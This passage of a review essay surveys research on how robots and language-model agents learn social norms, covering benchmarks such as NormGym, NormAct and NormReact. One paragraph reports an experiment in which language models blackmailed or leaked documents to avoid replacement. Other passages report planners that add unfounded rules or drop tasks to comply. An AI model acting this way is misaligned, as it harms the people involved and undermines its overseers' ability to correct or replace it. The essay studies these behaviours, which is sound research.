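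The demonstrator was a program trained to reach the baskets quickly while avoiding violations, so many of the "obligations" to walk north or east are probably only steps on a short route. The paper acknowledges that such an action may merely be the best one available. Its method is useful for keeping a robot within behaviour that people have already shown to be acceptable, but it doesn't show which parts of that behaviour anyone requires.

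### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot could also record how much it doesn't know. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) attaches an interval between 0 and 1 to each norm. For "talking is permitted in the library", the lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1. It narrows as evidence comes in, and its centre moves towards the share of people who endorse the norm.

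One test used two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One agent always had its correct location, while the other had only an uncertain estimate around the doorway. Both learned from people's answers about what was permitted in each place.

| Norm | People who agreed | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking is permitted in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
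| Talking is permitted in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking is permitted in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking is permitted in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

The first agent's intervals all contain the true share. The second agent's intervals are narrower and all miss it, though only just in the last row. The second agent counted data from the doorway towards both rooms, so it had more data for each room and became more confident, but some of that data came from the wrong room. The width of an interval therefore reflects how much evidence a robot has, but not whether the robot has assigned that evidence to the right context.

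The intervals distinguish ignorance from disagreement. The researchers had no answers about using computers in the boardroom, so the first agent's interval for that norm stayed at 0 to 1. But the method does not distinguish a norm from a preference, because people had already done so when they answered the question "Is this action permitted here?" To learn from raw behaviour, Sarathy and colleagues would treat a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing the norm of being quiet, which assumes that the behaviour reflects a norm and not a preference, the same point left undetermined in the queue example.

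### A robot that learns who owns what

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from what people tell it about its own actions. Suppose it reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has conveyed that the mug is Casey's and that this is why the robot should not pick it up.

The robot separately stores a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns". It looks for rules that cover the forbidden cases without covering the allowed ones. It can also use a rule to infer ownership. If it knows the rule about throwing things away and someone stops it from discarding a can, it infers that the can probably belongs to somebody.

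This creates its own identification problem, because the person might instead be enforcing a rule the robot hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues address this by having the robot look for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

They tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of them owned by three agents, and three hidden rules. When the robot received permissions for every block and knew the owners, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, the figure fell to 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and people corrected its mistakes. It made about 6 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that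 couldn't learn would have made 15.

Telling the robot whether an action is forbidden removes the ambiguity about actions nobody takes. The robot assumes that anything not forbidden is allowed, the opposite of the supermarket learner's assumption. It learns nothing from watching how people treat each other's belongings, and it relies on people telling the truth. In one demonstration, a real Baxter robot refused a second user's request to throw away the first user's object, but complied once the second user claimed to be the object's only owner.

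### Norms that cost something to follow

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that infers norms from what people give up to follow them, evidence that Malle and colleagues said no algorithm could exploit. The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms while pursuing their own interests, so when others act against those interests, a norm becomes a more likely explanation. It can learn without anyone being scolded, but it needs a good model of what the others want.

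In one simulation, agents collected apples beside a river that gradually became polluted. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, updated the probability of each of 68 possible norms, and accepted those whose probability reached 95%.

When all five norms were in force, the newcomer had accepted 83% of them by the end (its recall), but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real (its precision). On average, it learned about four real norms and roughly nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, its recall had been 25% and its precision 47%. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real norms, but also increased the share of its accepted norms that were false.

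Some of the false norms were variations on real ones, with a different pollution threshold, for example. Others came from coincidence. The newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted, but the cleaner kept the river clean enough that pollution seldom got that high, so nobody had the chance to break the supposed rule. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

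The newcomer also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because it often took the failures as evidence that the duty did not exist, rather than that it was hard to fulfil.

### Inferring what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning focuses on prohibitions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inferring hidden constraints from experts who respect them. The learner typically starts with a known goal and looks for better ways of reaching it that the experts avoid.

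Suppose the shortest way to a hospital lift is 20 metres through a waiting room, but every visitor takes a 30-metre corridor. If the robot knows that visitors want the shortest walk, it can infer that they are not allowed to cross the waiting room. Knowing what people want therefore removes much of the ambiguity about actions nobody takes. But if visitors choose the corridor because it has windows, a robot that assumes they want the shortest walk will infer a prohibition that does not exist. The robot also cannot infer whether visitors are allowed into a storeroom that is on nobody's way.

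Newer methods still rely on purposeful demonstrators. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) needs no examples of unsafe behaviour because it assumes that demonstrators act optimally. *ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to constraints on the order of events, written in temporal logic.

The constraint a robot learns may also differ from the one people had in mind. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), the learner recovers the set of situations from which failure can no longer be avoided, which is larger than the set of failures. Suppose the demonstrators push a heavy cart that takes two metres to stop. They will never move at full speed within two metres of a bed, so the robot learns to avoid this too. A lighter robot that copied this constraint would be needlessly cautious, while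 a heavier one could hit the bed.

### Norm or habit?

Language models learn a great deal about human norms in training, so recent tests use arbitrary norms that the models cannot have learned already. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes adjusted after being penalised for their own violations, but had difficulty learning from how other agents behaved.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a norm from a habit. A newcomer joined a group of language-model agents discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their answers only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. In one experiment, the group also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a triangle and the made-up word "velmish". One model wrote down a rule that required the symbol and all the habits.

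The better a model followed the norm, the more of the habits it tended to copy, and it kept copying them even when the researchers penalised it for this. Models designed to take account of when the group refused to answer copied the habits less, but did not stop. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, but copy them less when there is another explanation.

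The newcomer could not have told the norm from the habits by reading the group's messages alone, because the messages contained both. But the newcomer could have left out "velmish" once and seen whether the others still answered.

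## Learning from sanctions, feedback and simulation

In reinforcement learning, the learner has to try an action before it can receive a reward or a penalty for it. In a chat between language models, a model can do this harmlessly by leaving out "velmish" to see whether the others still answer. A hospital robot could in principle find out what people demand of it in the same way, but it would have to fail to stop for a stretcher to learn whether it must stop for them.

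Malle and colleagues do not want robots to learn by trial and error among people. If a robot picks a random action 5% of the time, and a fifth of its random actions are rude or worse, it will offend or endanger somebody about 100 times in 10,000 actions. It would also have to repeat some of its mistakes, because one complaint is rarely enough to show which part of its behaviour was wrong.

### Little praise and few corrections

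A more considerate robot could wait for people to react to ordinary behaviour, whether its own or someone else's, but they rarely do. Because people expect compliance, they save most of their praise for behaviour that goes beyond what a norm requires, as Malle and colleagues point out. They praise omissions even less. For example, hardly anyone congratulates a student for not cheating on a test.

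Praise can mislead a robot that learns from it. Suppose visitors thank a hospital robot when it carries their bags but say nothing when it gives way to a bed. If the robot learned only from thanks, it would rank carrying bags above giving way, although giving way is what staff demand.

Corrections are scarce where people follow a norm well. Suppose one customer in 100 jumps the queue, and the others object half the time. A robot watching the shop would see one objection for every 200 customers. If only one customer in 1,000 jumped the queue, it would see one for every 2,000 and need ten times as long to learn from the corrections. The robot could prompt corrections sooner by jumping the queue itself, but Malle and colleagues think this way of learning has considerable drawbacks.

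The people who do react may also be poor teachers, and a few will deliberately teach a robot to misbehave. Malle and colleagues, who note that children face the same problem, trust the rest of the community to make up for bad teachers. That seems reasonable on a ward where the same nurses see the robot every day, but less so on a pavement where most people meet it once.

### Practising on simulated people

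In simulation, a robot can make any number of mistakes without offending real people, and simulated pedestrians can be programmed to object every time. But somebody has to build the simulated world, and Malle and colleagues suspect that this may be as hard as building the norms into the robot from the start.

Suppose an engineer trains a delivery robot to move through simulated crowds. Each simulated pedestrian walks towards a destination, and the robot loses points whenever it comes within half a metre of a pedestrian. With enough practice, the robot will keep half a metre away, because that is the norm the engineer put in. It will not learn to stay off kerb ramps if no simulated pedestrian uses a wheelchair. The engineer could add wheelchair users and a penalty for blocking them, but only after realising that the ramps matter. The engineer would then still be specifying the norm by hand,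 in the simulation instead of in the robot.

How simulated pedestrians move matters as much as what they object to. If they always step aside, the robot reaches its destination fastest by driving straight at them. On a real pavement it would then make a family on foot get out of its way, which is what the Chicago resident complained about.

This circularity affects which norms a robot can learn, but simulation can still teach it how to follow norms it already has. A robot that has the norm of giving way can practise when to slow down and on which side to pass. Simulation can also reveal consequences that nobody programmed. Before the San Francisco blackout, a simulation of several hundred driverless taxis sharing about 70 remote assistants might well have shown cars getting stuck at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

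Designers could also use language models to simulate how people react. The models were trained on a great deal of text about people's reactions, so nobody would have to write each reaction by hand. Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang and colleagues tested how realistic the simulated reactions would be, according to Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They built NormReact, a set of 450 situations in which someone breaks a norm. People and six language models answered the same 16 questions about each situation, including what friends, acquaintances and strangers would probably do.

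All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation, gossip and avoidance more often than people did. The gap was especially clear where people thought onlookers would do nothing. The models' predictions also matched people's less well when those in the situation were less close to each other. This is a problem for robots in public places because they mostly deal with strangers.

A robot that practised on such simulated people would probably become too cautious, because it would learn to expect a scolding for things that real people let pass. However, the study compared the models with what people expect onlookers to do, not with what onlookers actually do, and people's expectations may also be wrong.

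### Sanctions that do not name the rule

Even a realistic reaction is hard to learn from. Researchers have begun to call the necessary skill "normative competence". Wynn and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, use the term for an agent's ability to discern and follow a group's implicit rules without relying on prior knowledge of particular norms. Hadfield studies how communities class conduct as "okay" or "not okay". In *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences profile of her work, she contrasts this with the usual approach in AI, which is to build in values as if they were fixed.

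A competent newcomer has to notice a sanction, connect it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjust. Connecting it to the behaviour is the hardest step, because sanctions often don't identify the rule that was broken. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and exclusion among the usual forms, and online communities often remove a post without explaining why. If a visitor steps away from a robot, the reason could be its speed, its noise or how close it came, or the visitor may have been leaving anyway.

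Their experiment reproduces this problem. When the newcomer's message broke the hidden norm, the other agents replied only "No response." A newcomer that only kept a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when it used a frontier model. It did much better when the researchers added a separate component that looked for a norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. One version compared messages that followed the norm with messages that had been refused, roughly as a person might.

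The researchers penalised the newcomer for copying the group's unenforced habits by limiting its messages to 200 words and giving other agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside for them. The models did not become more selective about what they copied, and most followed the norm less. Both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the model that had done best until then.

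In these experiments, the researchers set how much the newcomer watched and how much it took part. Because it could not choose when to do each, it could not easily test one habit at a time. The models did not separate norms from habits using the evidence they were given, but the results do not show how well a model would do if it could gather its own.

### Fifty hidden norms in a café

Li and colleagues tested normative competence in a setting closer to a robot's. In their benchmark, NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café, laid out as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and any agent that breaks it loses points and is marked with a red X for one step.

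The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot recall them from its training text. Some restrict where agents may go, and others restrict when they may move, how they queue, or who may use which seats.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and keeps a written hypothesis about it. Afterwards the researchers freeze the hypothesis and test the newcomer in new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The table gives the results for the café.

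| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human performances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | No more than two agents in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
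| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% |

The models struggled mainly with working out the norm, rather than with following it or reaching the goals. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of the goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm. Once the models had a hypothesis about the norm, it carried over fairly well to other rooms, such as a bank or a library, where Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3%.

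The human score of 88.0% was meant to check that people could solve the tasks, and it does not show how an average person would do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each.

NormGym also shows how poorly plain trial and error can work. Li and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Its joint success rate was 8.0% with one type of neural network and 12.7% with another. With the first type, it reached every goal when violations and collisions carried no penalties, but only 10.7% of its goals when they did. It may have learned to avoid penalties by moving little.

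### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

The models' hypotheses improved most after the models themselves broke the norm, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. The human participants reported relying mostly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the hypothesis that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. NormGym sanctions every violation, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the hypothesis. The model dropped it only when it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

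The design may exaggerate this difference. Sanctions a model received appeared in its text prompt, whereas sanctions on other agents appeared as marks in the picture. The model's memory also covered only the last ten steps, plus a short record of earlier violations. But the limited memory can't fully explain the 173 moves, because at about three per step, roughly thirty of them fell within it at any time.

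Even successful models added rules that were not part of the norm. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a rule about which exit to use and a ban on standing in certain areas. In its final hypotheses, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the norm. A robot that followed such rules would seldom offend anyone, but it might take unnecessary detours.

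Li and colleagues also checked whether the models merely copied what they saw. They chose eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms but did worse on two that forbade a particular door. This result is more encouraging than the habit-copying that Wynn and colleagues found. However, Li and colleagues had picked norms the model already handled well, and a red X is a much clearer signal than a refusal to answer.

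Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). Training on permitted actions alone produced one success, and training on judgements alone produced none. The trained model still hardly revised its hypotheses in response to what others did. A larger model might gain more, but they did not train one.

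Norms are easier to learn in NormGym than in a real café because the norm never changes and sanctions are immediate, public and certain. The researchers also put at least one agent that ignores the norm into every community where a model learned, so that there would be violations to observe. This ensures a supply of corrections, which a robot would rarely see in a well-behaved café.

In another way the benchmark is harder than real life. A robot in a real café can start from what it knows about queues and tables, while NormGym is designed to make such knowledge useless. The scores therefore measure how well models pick up an unfamiliar local norm, and are weak evidence of their manners in general. Stronger models have come out since these tests and may well do better.

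### Asking people to compare actions

If spontaneous reactions are scarce and hard to interpret, designers can ask people to compare possible actions, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Arnold and Scheutz consider reinforcement learning and other purely data-driven techniques inadequate for robots that interact with people in real time. Learning social norms from human feedback might also require too many comparisons, and many situations have no agreed answer for a robot to learn.

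Twenty yes-or-no circumstances combine in more than a million ways, but a reward model does not need a comparison for each combination, because it generalises from the comparisons it has. People can also give feedback that covers many situations at once. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot learned faster when teachers could tell it which rooms were acceptable to cross, instead of how to move through any particular room. In a building with 12 rooms of 100 squares each, judging rooms instead of squares could replace up to 1,200 judgements with 12.

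This answers much of the worry about cost, but it also moves towards the position of Arnold and Scheutz, who want robots to learn explicit norms. "Stay out of the laundry room" is a norm stated in words.

The lack of agreed answers is harder to deal with. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a person preferring action A to action B depends on the difference between their rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

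If 90% of people prefer action A to action B, A's reward is about 2.2 higher than B's. If people split evenly, the two rewards are equal, as they would be if nobody cared which action the robot took. A robot could then treat the choice as unimportant even when half the people on a ward strongly object to one of the actions.

Designers could instead preserve the disagreement by training a model to predict what share of people would object, and have the robot ask or hold back when that share is large. Wynn and colleagues note that methods already exist for representing a range of values within a population, but these treat the values as unchanging.

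Designers could also get better feedback by asking customers what people in that shop demand of one another, instead of which action they prefer. Many customers might prefer the action that lets them skip the queue, but they would probably answer the question about shared demands differently, and that answer is much closer to a norm. Comparisons based on this question could teach a robot a good deal about familiar situations, even if they leave it unprepared for new ones.

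### A penalty as a price

A more basic objection is that no amount of feedback can teach an obligation, because a reward cannot express one. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) compare a penalty in training to a speeding fine, which a driver in enough of a hurry may decide to pay. They argue that training similarly turns "do not do X" into "doing X reduces the reward", and a large enough gain will outweigh the reduction.

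Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must keep private messages confidential. The norm covers every form of disclosure, including quoting, paraphrasing and forms that never appeared in training. It also rules out certain reasons for leaking, so the agent must give no weight to the fact that a leak would close the deal. Other norms can still override confidentiality, for instance if a message reveals a threat to someone's safety.

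A reward loses this structure because it scores the deal and the leak on the same scale. It records how strongly a consideration counts, but not which considerations override others, as Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argued in *Norms at a Price* (2026). *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues similarly that a robot that has learned only which action to choose cannot represent a conflict between norms.

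NormGym's scoring illustrates the problem. A newcomer gains 10 points for each of its two goals, and loses 0.1 for each step and 20 for each violation. Breaking the norm never improves its score, because there is always a compliant route to both goals. But suppose someone blocked that route, and every remaining route to the goals crossed a forbidden square once. A newcomer that crossed it and finished in 20 steps would score 20 − 20 − 2 = −2. One that respected the norm and waited until the episode ended after 100 steps would score −10, so a newcomer that maximised its score would cross the square.

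A higher penalty would fix this case, but Baum and colleagues expect real-world agents to sometimes face larger gains than their training allowed for. They cite an experiment that put 16 language models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Two of the models used blackmail in 96% of runs, and the models' reasoning included statements that it was wrong.

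One alternative to adding everything into a single score is a method called ordered normative restraining bolts, which AIhub describes as treating each norm as a separate objective and ranking the objectives. If the norms rank above the task, no amount of success at the task can make up for a violation. Baum and colleagues accept that a strict order prevents this trade-off, but object that it also fixes which norm gives way in every context, and that practical methods follow the order only within a tolerance. The fixed order is a serious drawback for social norms because their priorities depend on the situation, as the example of the electrician in the library shows.

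A better reply is that a learner penalised for breaking a norm may come to treat it as a real constraint, rather than weighing the penalty against the gain. Children learn norms partly from scolding, which is also a penalty, yet many grow into adults who would not consider stealing from a friend however much they stood to gain. Baum and colleagues' claim is about what training rewards, and they allow that something like a real constraint could develop inside a trained network. They add that nothing in the reward favours a constraint over weighing penalties against gains, and that we cannot tell from the system's behaviour which it has learned.

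They also exempt training without penalties, such as learning from demonstrations or from documents that explain the norms. The developer of one of the blackmailing models reported that its later models never blackmailed in this test after training on such documents and on stories about ethical AI. Baum and colleagues reply that this result covers only situations where a violation would be noticed. The result still suggests that explaining a norm can achieve something that a penalty did not.

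The argument also matters less for some norms than for others. Baum and colleagues accept that people rightly weigh speed limits against other considerations, and much the same is true of manners on a pavement or in a corridor. A robot may reasonably block a doorway for a moment while a frail patient rests. But if a patient refuses care, the time a robot would save by ignoring the refusal should not count as a reason to do so.

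## Norms learned from text: what language models know and what they do

A robot would have much less to learn from sanctions and feedback if it started with the norms that language models pick up from text. If any data can counter Arnold and Scheutz's argument, text probably can, because people who write about norms often give their reasons.

### Guessing the average answer

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenes, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenes from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for each scene.

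The researchers scored the model and the people by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's average rating. Suppose the group averages for three scenes are 7.5, 1.0 and 5.5, and a participant answers 9, 2 and 5. The participant is off by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which gives an error of 1.0. GPT-4.5's error was 0.68, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and the model still did better than 553 of the participants.

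In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models. With rounded answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

The blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) explains that a good score here means agreement with the average human judgement. The models had an advantage because the researchers asked them to predict the average but asked people for their own ratings. If half the participants rated a scene 9 and half rated it 0, every participant would be 4.5 points from the average, while a model that answered 4.5 would get a perfect score for a view that nobody holds. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared standard, not a personal taste.

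The same researchers made the comparison fairer in a 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. This time they asked 320 people to estimate the average and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though they were asked for an average.

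### Mistakes that models share

The models' largest errors involved behaviour at the movies and in church. People gave mumbling at the movies an average of 4.00, but all four models in the 2025 study rated it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that "mumbling" usually sounds like a fault, whereas in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. The models also rated kissing at the movies as much more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels are full of it. Three of the four rated reading in church lower than people did, and people may have had hymns or scripture in mind. These explanations are guesses, but the mumbling example resembles the problem of letter and spirit, because someone who mumbles is respecting the reason for keeping quiet.

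When one model overrated a scene, the others tended to overrate it too. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that rise and fall together exactly. This limits what a designer can gain by averaging several models. If each model has a typical error of *e* and any two models' errors correlate at *r*, the typical error of an average of *n* models is:

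e × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, averaging four models reduces the error by only about 21%, and adding more models can't bring the reduction above about 29%. If the errors were independent, averaging four models would halve the error and averaging a hundred would cut it to a tenth.

The follow-up study found much the same contrast. Averaging the models' estimates helped little. Individual people made much worse estimates than the models, but their mistakes differed, so averaging their estimates helped a great deal. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked substantially better than using either alone. A hospital that wanted to know what its visitors expect of a robot would therefore probably learn more by asking a few dozen of them than by querying a second model.

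### The same behaviour in ninety societies

All those ratings came from one country. In *NORMAD*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can adjust to other countries' norms. They used GPT-4 to turn etiquette norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. In one story, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the benchmark, in Egypt he should have left a little food to signal abundance.

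A model had to classify what the character did as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. It received the story with one of three kinds of background information:

| Information given | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 82–88% | 96% |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host | 59–63% | 92% |
| The country only | 51–56% | Not tested |

The 92% comes from a very small test, in which three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are also several generations old. They tended to label actions acceptable even when they weren't. Given only the country, the better models correctly classified 75% of the acceptable actions but only 43% of the violations.

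Newer models still have trouble with cultural differences. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenes. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scene.

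The models understated the differences between societies. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scene. The correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33 when averaged over the scenes. It depended heavily on the behaviour, and for GPT-5 it was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking.

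The survey samples were mostly students and were not representative. This probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Asking in the local language helped the models somewhat, but none detected the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models without naming a country. In three of the four models, the answers were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. A robot that uses such a model without being told which country it is in will therefore follow roughly the model's idea of American norms.

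Even a perfect set of national averages would be too coarse for many robots. The two wards that reacted so differently to the delivery robot TUG were in the same hospital. A rating also measures how acceptable an action is, not how strongly people demand it. Waving to a friend in one's own room scored 7.72 out of 9 in the American survey, but nobody is obliged to do it. A robot that had memorised every rating would have a good idea of what not to do, but it might not know what it is obliged to do, such as putting the mop back.

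### Polite and rude ways to reach a goal

A language model that plans a robot's actions has to apply norms that nobody has mentioned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks. In every scene, the robot could reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm.

One task is to reach a rubbish bin across a road, with a marked crossing in view. In another, the robot is hungry and wants the bread on the table, and the norm is to wash the plate afterwards. The planner sees the scene from the robot's position, along with a map that labels the objects, and chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as walking to an object or speaking to someone. Only the actions are scored, so a planner that writes that it should be considerate but then walks through traffic gets no credit for what it wrote.

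Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three versions of each instruction. The first gave only the goal. The second added a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and the third stated the norm. With only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. They did both in 20.3%. This table shows how often they followed the norm:

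| Norm | Goal only | General reminder | Norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before using a host's belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Speak to someone before taking a toy near them | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Cross at the marked crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Join the back of the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back after use | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
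| Wash the plate after eating | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| All 11 norms | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

Even without the tasks involving the mop, the plate and turning off a tap, average compliance with only the goal given would still be poor, at about 31%. In those three tasks, the norm applies after the robot has reached its goal, so a planner that stops when the job is done will fail.

Stating the norm helped a great deal overall, but the planners still failed to achieve the goal while following the norm in about half of the trials. Some had trouble carrying out the norm, as at the road crossing, where stating it made almost no difference. Others followed the norm at the expense of the task. In one scene, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating this norm raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner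 both complied and asked someone suitable for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In many of the other trials, it apparently complied by asking nobody.

The benchmark uses short, synthetic scenes and reflects one view of good manners, which is debatable in places. For example, a guest who finishes a piece of bread at a friend's house may reasonably leave the plate for the host. But few people would defend walking into someone's bedroom to look for a ball without asking, and the planners almost always failed that test unless reminded.

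### Noticing the facts that matter

A planner might break a norm because it does not know the norm, does not notice that the norm applies, or cannot turn it into suitable actions. Zhao and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by giving one planner, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help with the same scenes.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
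| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A general reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint written by a small vision model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The norm itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database, NormBank, contains more than 150,000 entries about what is expected, normal or taboo in particular settings. A program gave the planner the five entries that best matched each scene, but this barely affected the planner's behaviour. Describing the scene in a sentence, for example by mentioning a marked crossing visible between the robot and its destination, more than tripled compliance and worked nearly as well as stating the norm.

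The natural interpretation is that Gemini had already learned most of these norms and could often act on them, and that its main difficulty was picking out the few facts in the picture that made a norm relevant. If so, giving robots longer lists of norms will achieve little unless they also get better at recognising when a norm applies.

However, the descriptions also contained hints. The bedroom description told the planner to consider whether it should enter, even though the door was open. The bread description mentioned that the food would dirty the plate and that there was a sink nearby. Even a neutral sentence can work as a hint, because mentioning the crossing suggests that it matters. A fairer test would compare these descriptions with equally long ones about irrelevant details, such as the colour of the buildings. The database result is also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues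 did not check separately whether the five norms were relevant to the scene.

Hints from the small vision model provide better evidence that noticing matters. The researchers trained this model on separate images to describe the relevant facts and suggest a norm, and it identified the right norm 67.3% of the time. When they hid the picture from the small model and showed it only the goal, Gemini's compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, and the share of trials in which Gemini did both fell from 46.0% to 15.8%. Useful hints therefore depended on what was in the scene. The result also suggests that engineers can use data to train a robot to notice more.

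### Which mug?

Norms also affect what people mean. If someone in a shared kitchen asks for "a mug", and one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them, they probably want the clean one. But if they are washing up, they probably want a dirty one. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, including Scheutz, tested whether language models can work this out from written descriptions.

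They wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected came first or tied for first, and used templates to turn these into 9,000 cases. The cases involve seven norms, such as serving drinks in clean cups, and two priority rules, such as dealing with hazards before dirty items.

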